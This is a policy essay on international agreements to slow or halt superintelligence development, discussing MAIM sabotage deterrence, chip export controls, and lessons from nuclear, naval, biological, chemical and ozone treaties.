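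### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats like these without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now runs AI at Meta. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a bid for AI dominance to provoke an attack by rivals. Even rivals that expected the developers to lose control of the AI would have reason to sabotage the project, since the loss of control could also threaten the rivals' survival.

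The sabotage might begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and end with missiles aimed at data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also want states to keep chips away from terrorists and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI.

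The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but the comparison is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, before its rival's project succeeds, and has to judge from outside when an ordinary AI project has become a bid for dominance. It could act too late to stop the project, or so early that it attacks a commercial data centre for nothing.

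The invented race shows roughly what MAIM requires. In its first version, a state that races alone expects +20 and its rival −40, while mutual restraint gives each −2. Suppose that a sabotaged racer ends up with −12, having lost its lead and the money it spent. Racing is then worse than restraint only if sabotage would succeed at least 69% of the time. The threat must also be believable. If successful sabotage raises the rival's result from −40 to −2 but might start a war in which the rival would lose 200 points, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 19%. A computer virus might keep the risk that low, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil probably wouldn't.

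Better defences could make MAIM more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), companies might harden their projects so well that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, leaving only the threat of missiles, which would be very unstable. Good security is otherwise desirable, since it protects model weights from theft. But a government that wanted MAIM to last would have to leave its own best projects somewhat vulnerable, and would struggle to get a company or a defence ministry to accept that.

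MAIM also deters only obvious attempts at dominance. Two countries could improve their models side by side for years without either triggering an attack, and one of them could still lose control of its AI. And MAIM provides no way to determine when it would be safe to go further. So it can't replace an agreement to pace or halt AI.

The threat of sabotage could support a treaty, though. A treaty could define the line that nobody may cross, and inspectors could supply better evidence than spies. A state that broke a clear promise would find it harder to portray sabotage as unprovoked aggression. The possibility of sabotage would also give the treaty some force against a superpower. The MIRI draft combines the two, and Scher and colleagues state the threat in the text because they think it works better when it is clear. Jeremie Harris would rather leave it unstated. Ambiguity makes a deal easier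 to sign, but it increases the risk that a government will misjudge what its rival would do.

### Chip controls as leverage or containment

Export controls already give the United States and its allies a milder way to put pressure on China. Amodei's November 2026 restatement of the plan calls for Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Current figures from The Korea Times imply a ratio of five to one. A larger lead might let American companies slow down safely, and China would gain more from a limit that stopped the gap from growing.

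But a penalty gives leverage in a negotiation only if the other side can get it lifted. If Washington plans to keep the controls whatever Beijing agrees to, China would get no chips even if it accepted limits on its AI. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think China would refuse any deal that made it permanently second. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they say the United States should instead be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal, which China could accept.

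The controls can also make a genuine safety proposal look like a trick. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Describing China as a threat may also weaken public support for cooperation in democracies. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study didn't cover political leaders. Falcucci accepts that the controls may be justified and objects mainly to leading with them in an offer to cooperate.

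The United States has not used its chip controls consistently for any one purpose, including safety. The Biden administration presented them as a matter of national security, but Fortune (2025) observed that Trump seemed to treat them as tools for economic deals. In 2025 he allowed Nvidia to resume selling China its H20 chip, which had been barred. Rhodium Group, a research firm, saw the reversal partly as a bargaining move and partly as an admission that China had leverage of its own. China supplies much of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it began requiring licences to export them. The Asia Society calls the result a "two-way leverage contest". American negotiators who threaten to tighten chip controls must therefore expect a Chinese threat in return, and they may have to use their leverage to secure minerals instead of an AI agreement.

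Export controls also affect verification. They limit the number of advanced chips in China, so inspectors would have fewer to track. But Chinese companies that obtained chips illegally will be reluctant to register them. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors accused three people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The controls also give China another reason to build chip factories that no foreign inspector has visited.

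A bargain could reverse this by offering China advanced chips on condition that they go to declared sites and stay under inspection. China would get computing power for its economy, and inspectors would know where the chips were. The offer's appeal would depend on how much China wants the chips, and the evidence on that is mixed. Executives at Chinese AI companies complain of a severe shortage. Yet after Washington lifted its ban on the more powerful H200 in January 2026, the commerce secretary testified that no sales had been completed and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, as The Washington Times reported in May. If Beijing is holding back purchases to protect its own chipmakers, the United States will get fewer concessions for its chips each year as those chipmakers improve.

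## What nuclear arms control achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of treaties limiting their most dangerous weapons even though they deeply distrusted each other. Their first limit on nuclear testing did not come until 18 years after Hiroshima. Their first cap on missiles came after 27 years, and their first agreement to destroy a whole class of missiles after 42.

### The Baruch Plan

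The first and most ambitious attempt at nuclear arms control was a plan for an international Atomic Development Authority, which an American committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, endorsed in March 1946. The authority would control the materials and facilities needed for atomic weapons worldwide, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory adds that the planners wanted the authority's staff to be at the forefront of nuclear science, because a body that only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognize a new threat.

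Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations in June and added automatic penalties that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing checks afterwards. The United States wouldn't give up its bombs before controls existed, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept controls while only the Americans had bombs. The UN commission backed Baruch by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviets could veto the plan in the Security Council. The plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

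Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files to show that he approved a Soviet call for international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked his position for lacking one. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The United States made no concessions either.

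The Baruch Plan is the closest nuclear parallel to a halt on superintelligence, since it was meant to stop a race between great powers before both had the weapon. One failure can't prove that such a halt is impossible, but it does show how a plan looks to the country that is behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and warns that rivals will see an AI agreement the same way if it locks in one country's lead.

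### Test bans

In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The next year, after years of public protest against radioactive fallout, the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Each country watched for violations with its own sensors, so none had to admit inspectors.

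*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no clear case of a party breaking the treaty. The main doubt concerns a possible explosion that an American satellite detected in 1979. But the treaty allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require, and both kept testing underground for almost three decades. France and China didn't sign, and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

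A 1996 treaty would ban every nuclear explosion, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have refused. The treaty's organization built a detection system anyway, with about 300 sensor stations planned around the world. The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments could likewise prepare to verify an AI agreement before they agree on its limits.

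### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognized nuclear powers promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promised in return to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the non-nuclear members keep their promise. Governments had founded the agency in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and guard against its military use.

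Each state without nuclear weapons reports where its nuclear material is and how much it has. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then count and weigh containers, test samples and install sealed cameras. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90% chance of noticing a theft large enough for one bomb. This system cost about $150 million in 2022.

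The inspections worked well at the sites that states declared. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from one of them. But inspectors failed to notice secret sites that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while they were members. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and the world did not learn how close Iraq had come to a bomb until after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

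The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country, usually with 24 hours' notice. Each state must accept it separately, and many haven't. Even with these powers, the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. An inspectorate for AI would probably need the same help, and would have to decide how far to trust tips from a government with its own interests.

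No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine countries have them today. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided they didn't want a bomb. The treaty may still have influenced that decision, because a government has less reason to build a bomb if it can see that its neighbours aren't building one. The states that cheated avoided the inspected sites and built separate ones at great expense, which suggests that the inspections hindered them.

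### Limits between the superpowers

Washington and Moscow also limited their own weapons, and they checked each other without the IAEA.

| Agreement | Main limit | How the parties checked it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
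| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections, monitors at factory gates, satellites | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchanges, satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| SORT, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed long-range warheads each | No methods of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
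| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchanges, satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

The checks became stricter as the two sides gained experience. Soviet leaders rejected inspections in 1972 because they feared espionage, so SALT I and the ABM Treaty relied on satellites. By 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each had monitors living beside one of the other's missile factories. They couldn't go inside, but they could examine anything leaving the site that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design.

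SALT I changed little, because it held launchers near the numbers each side already had or was building and let both sides put more warheads on each missile. According to the data site Voronoi, the American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, before any treaty capped them. The Soviet stockpile passed 40,000 in the mid-1980s, more than ten years after SALT I. The ABM Treaty probably did more to restrain the race, because a country whose rival has few defences needs fewer missiles to get past them.

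SORT is an even clearer case of governments promising what they already planned. Its limit applied only on the last day of 2012. American intelligence agencies thought they couldn't confidently verify Russian compliance once START I had expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal would cost too much. Baker reports that the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis called the treaty "domestic political theater".

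Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed modern missiles that they would otherwise have kept. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a new missile in the banned range. A government has no reason to violate a ban on weapons it doesn't want, so the violation suggests that the treaty was holding Russia back. American intelligence detected the violation, but Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

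The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and roughly 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83%. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count, notes that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and neither Russia nor the United States needed or could easily afford so many weapons, so arms control probably deserves less credit than politicians often give it. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections.

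The treaties in the table limited missiles, bombers and the warheads ready for use, but none required anyone to dismantle a warhead. START I required both sides to remove launchers, and its inspections let each side confirm that the other was shrinking its forces, which made further cuts less risky. The treaties therefore contributed to the reductions, though probably less than the end of the Cold War did.

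### After New START

New START was failing years before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in more than half a century (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026).

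Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense because it left out Russia's short-range weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

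China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any limit, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between Washington and Moscow to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Nearly eight months after New START expired, negotiations still hadn't begun. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) quotes a Kremlin spokesman who expected the talks to take a long time once they started.

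On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, found in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that American and Russian military stockpiles had stayed fairly stable in 2025. It expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years. If they do, that will be some evidence that New START was restraining them, although China's build-up gives the United States a separate reason to deploy more.

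### What the successes had in common

The successful agreements mostly came when four conditions were in place.

Nuclear rivals have tended to reach agreements when their forces were roughly equal. The Baruch Plan failed while only the United States had the bomb, and SALT I was signed after the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles. China's current refusal to negotiate fits this pattern, since its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. Parity matters less when the weaker side doesn't want the weapon, which is how more than a hundred countries could agree in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to forgo nuclear weapons while five countries kept theirs.

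Missiles, bombers and launch silos are large, and satellites can photograph many of them. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them easier to track. Negotiators often limited what they could count, and this left gaps. SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could photograph them, but it didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and that number grew.

**A recent scare** can help bring about an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis came before the test ban, and Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon came before the Additional Protocol. But a scare isn't enough by itself. Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy less than a year after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and his plan failed.

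Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both wanted a deal. In 1985 they agreed that a nuclear war could not be won. In 1986 they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over American plans for missile defence. They signed the INF Treaty in 1987, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits their 1985 statement with helping to prepare the way for it. Xi, Putin and Trump repeated the statement in Shenzhen, but nothing has followed so far.

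These conditions come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are at best a rough guide. The United States and China have AI models of similar quality but very different amounts of computing power. Washington may see parity because the models are close, while Beijing focuses on the gap in computing power. The most alarming AI incident so far did little damage.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

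OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have both suggested an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that the technologies are too different. They do differ, but some of the differences matter more than others.

Governments own nuclear missiles and can order their destruction, but private companies build frontier AI, and their customers and shareholders would resist such an order. The IAEA does have experience with private business from inspecting commercial nuclear power plants. When other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear powers volunteered to open their own commercial plants to inspection. The United States could make a similar offer for its data centres.

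**Civilian use.** Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no sharp line between civilian and military programmes. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that the nuclear line wasn't sharp either. Most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where that line lay, and states settled the question by negotiation. Still, a strict limit on AI would affect far more of the economy than nuclear safeguards did, so more people would have a reason to oppose it.

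**Strategic value.** A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't, and even an old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI Frontiers argues that AI is more like electricity or engines, where better versions bring more power but no single threshold matters. This is a good argument against treating today's models like bombs, but a weaker one against banning superintelligence. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it considers the idea ambiguous and unproven.

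Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. AI Frontiers says that AI has no equivalent, because smugglers already get around chip controls and Chinese firms may eventually make equally good chips. Baker notes that the supply of high-end chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium. Both can be right, since the supply is concentrated now but may not stay that way. If so, chip-based verification will be easiest to set up in the next few years. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Finished AI models, unlike uranium, can also be copied.

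The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how fast AI changes. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Critics think the real figure is lower, perhaps by a factor of two to eight, but it doesn't fall every year. If it fell as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate the compute needed for a given AI capability is falling, 222 grams would be enough after two years, and inspectors would have to search for far smaller thefts.

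Nuclear inspectors look for violations using physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no comparable method for detecting a dangerous system before it does harm. This is one more reason for agreements to limit compute instead of dangerous abilities.

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, is more hopeful than most critics, but only about checking large training runs on specialized chips. States already let foreigners visit missile bases and look at sensitive centrifuges, and data-centre inspections may be no harder to accept. By his rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections or less. All this depends on checks that protect secrets, which engineers are still developing.

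He also recommends starting with a weak system designed so that governments can easily strengthen it. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its checks to all declared nuclear sites, and started searching properly for secret ones only after Iraq. Some improvements needed only a majority vote among member states and came quickly, while those that each country had to ratify took years longer. An AI treaty would need to let its inspectors adopt new methods by vote from the beginning, because the IAEA took 40 years to get from its founding to the Additional Protocol.

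## What other treaties on technology achieved

Governments have made more than 250,000 international treaties, and nuclear treaties are a small part of that total. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to find out whether treaties in general work. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for their results to be combined.

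### What 224 studies found

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). By convention, researchers consider a result unlikely to be due to chance if its Z-statistic is above about 2.

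Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few seem to have backfired. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was linked to more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's guide to the findings for policymakers, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

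Outside trade and finance, penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier adds that trade treaties worked with or without penalties, and that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to do better. The finding about small groups is mildly encouraging for plans that begin with the United States and China alone.

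Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller from ratification and absent from entry into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The researchers take this as evidence that negotiations change behaviour more than legal duties do. But a company that expects a ban may start changing its products as soon as its government signs. A study that compared the years before and after entry into force would then find little change, even if the company had acted only because the law was coming.

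The method has other limits. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, and another cuts it by 40%, with a standard error of 25 points. The first looks like a clear success because its Z-statistic is 4, while the second, at 1.6, looks like a failure even though it may have done far more good. The synthesis also leaves out treaties between two countries, such as SALT I and New START. And nearly every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members.

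States also choose which treaties to join. Böhmelt (2026) points out in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* that they may deliberately agree to easy targets, and then perfect compliance achieves nothing. Choosing treaties this way could also explain part of the finding on penalties, since governments accept penalties more readily in treaties they already plan to obey.

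Böhmelt's own results are a little more hopeful. He studied six international environmental organizations between 2008 and 2018 and found that countries had less air pollution when the organizations working with them performed better. The effect was small: the best performance was associated with about 3% less fine-particle pollution than the worst. Organizations did more good when they could act independently of their member governments, which argues for giving an AI inspectorate some freedom from the US and Chinese governments. *Effects of environmental provisions in international trade agreements on businesses and economies*, a review of 44 papers, found that environmental rules in trade agreements generally help too, depending on their design.

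Averages like these do little to explain why a particular treaty worked, so it helps to look at individual treaties meant to restrain a technology.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap much of his country's programme. The offer included six battle cruisers and seven battleships then under construction, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy on 6 February 1922. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States, and it stopped most battleship construction for ten years.

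The treaty needed no inspectors to do this, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. But the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. It did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons, so navies began building cruisers of almost exactly that size. Pen & Sword's *Warships After Washington* describes many ingenious attempts to get the most power out of ships within the rules. The United States also turned two unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers replaced battleships as the most important warships of the Second World War.

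A cap on training compute could likewise push companies towards better algorithms, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruisers and failed. The main dispute was between Britain and the United States, which were not enemies but wanted different kinds of cruiser. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) treats their rivalry as the first obstacle to naval limits, with the threats from Japan and Germany coming later. The next attempt, in London in 1930, produced a treaty. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, credits a determination not to fail again and the economic collapse that had strained every government's budget. The treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and extended the pause in battleship building by five years.

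Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Japan then built two battleships nearly twice the size the treaty had permitted. *London Naval Treaty* (Ramold, 2022) explains that the end of cooperation contributed to a new naval arms race before the Second World War.

Japan may have given up a good bargain. Naval Gazing (2018) argues that the treaty granted it far more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an all-out race. This assumes that Congress would have paid to outbuild Japan, which is doubtful, since the United States was slow to build the many additional cruisers that the 1930 treaty allowed. In any case, many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation. China might therefore refuse permanent second place, as Goldstein and Salib warn, even if it would fall further behind without a deal.

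*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* scores 22 agreements since the First World War from 0 for failure to 1 for success. The Washington treaty gets 0.4 and the London treaties get 0. The eight agreements that involved rival great powers and set national limits on weapons or troops average 0.48, compared with 0.81 for the other 14. A cap on American and Chinese computing power would belong with those eight. However, the scores depend partly on how long an agreement lasted and whether its members later went to war, so the Washington treaty loses points for a war it didn't cause, even though it held back battleship building for well over a decade.

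### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was greatly expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the new programme was meant to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more effective weapons. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted to catch up in genetic engineering found they could win support by stressing its military uses.

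In 1973 the Soviet government set up an agency called Biopreparat, which had about forty research and production facilities. FAS's *Biological Weapons* estimates that the whole bioweapons programme had a staff of 25,000 to 32,000. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the number at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in October 1989 (University of Maryland presentation, 2013), more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Alibek followed in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation that year. Western governments already had grounds for suspicion, especially a 1979 anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could make it open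 the laboratory.

Tens of thousands of people worked on Soviet biological weapons, yet the secret largely held for years, partly because information was restricted within the programme. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project, which might need only a few hundred people.

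Inspections would have made the programme harder to hide, but they might not have exposed it. Roughly half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, according to FAS, so a visitor could have seen a lot of real medical research. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would put commercial and military secrets at risk, the same trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

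The United States could accept a ban on biological weapons that it couldn't verify because it had already given up its own in 1969 and still had nuclear weapons, so it had little to lose if others cheated. Few people who want a halt on superintelligence would say that a country had little to lose if others broke it.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, provides for inspections, unlike the biological treaty. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, who also visit ordinary chemical plants. Since 2000 the convention has barred members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gave governments with a chemical industry a reason to join.

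The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons on 7 July 2023. By then, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, everything that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared (OPCW, 2023). The convention had 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members.

The United States destroyed its chemical weapons only partly because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The work took more than 30 years, according to the broadcaster VOA, so it began before the convention took effect. The country had already decided that it could do without most of these weapons, and it finished destroying them 11 years after the convention's final deadline. Inspections did allow other countries to confirm the destruction, which they couldn't have done from a government's word alone.

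Inspectors can only verify the destruction of weapons they know about. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, which had very little effect on the government. Britain also accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. Russia denies it. Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* reports that some states probably still keep secret reserves.

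A few litres of nerve agent are enough for an attack, so a state can destroy nearly all of its stockpile and remain dangerous. Similarly, a government could surrender thousands of AI chips under inspection and keep a copy of a powerful model on a few disks, though it would still need some chips to run it.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to demand short-notice inspections, even when they suspected cheating. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons mainly because it feared an American attack. No member could credibly threaten to attack Russia in the same way, or to attack the United States or China over AI.

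### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful treaty to restrict a technology. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and foam, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Negotiators later agreed on the protocol in only nine months, and 24 countries and the European Community signed it on 16 September 1987. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

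The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs over about 12 years. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme at the time, called it a "start and strengthen" treaty. Its members have since extended it to nearly 100 chemicals and cut the use of those chemicals by nearly 100%. Every country has joined, and the ozone layer should recover by about 2066.

The protocol could grow so quickly partly because of its voting rule. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list. The decision binds all members after six months, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which needs ratification. Members have used the quicker procedure six times and the slower one five times.

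The protocol also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members may not trade the listed chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to make the first cuts, and since 1990 a fund paid for by richer members has helped them switch to other chemicals.

These features worked under easier conditions than they would with AI. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, got only about 2% of its sales from them and expected to sell the replacements. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would save the United States far more by preventing skin cancer than it would cost, even if no other country followed. In terms of the invented race described earlier, the United States was better off holding back whatever its rivals did.

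Cheating also leaves evidence in the atmosphere that no government can hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since 2012. The next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action, and emissions fell again. This kind of monitoring would not work for AI, because a forbidden training run releases nothing that a sensor in another country could detect.

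The Montreal Protocol led many companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members agreed to amend the protocol to reduce those as well, and 172 countries had ratified the amendment by January 2026.

### What an AI agreement could copy

The Montreal Protocol's voting rule may be the most useful thing to borrow, but an AI agreement would probably need an even faster one. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, algorithms would become about 2.4 times as efficient during a six-month wait for a lower compute limit. If each new limit needed ratification that took two years, they would become 36 times as efficient. Persuading the United States and China to accept a limit they had voted against would be harder. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by giving each of them a veto.

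MIRI's proposal already includes trade restrictions on outsiders and help for poorer members. Neither would do much to bind the United States or China.

Penalties are difficult for the same reason. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, suggest that the United States favours international enforcement when it would change other countries' behaviour a lot and American behaviour little. Since most AI computing capacity is American, a strict limit would change American behaviour most. If Hovi and Skodvin are right, American negotiators would probably resist enforcement, the feature that Hoffman and colleagues found most promising.

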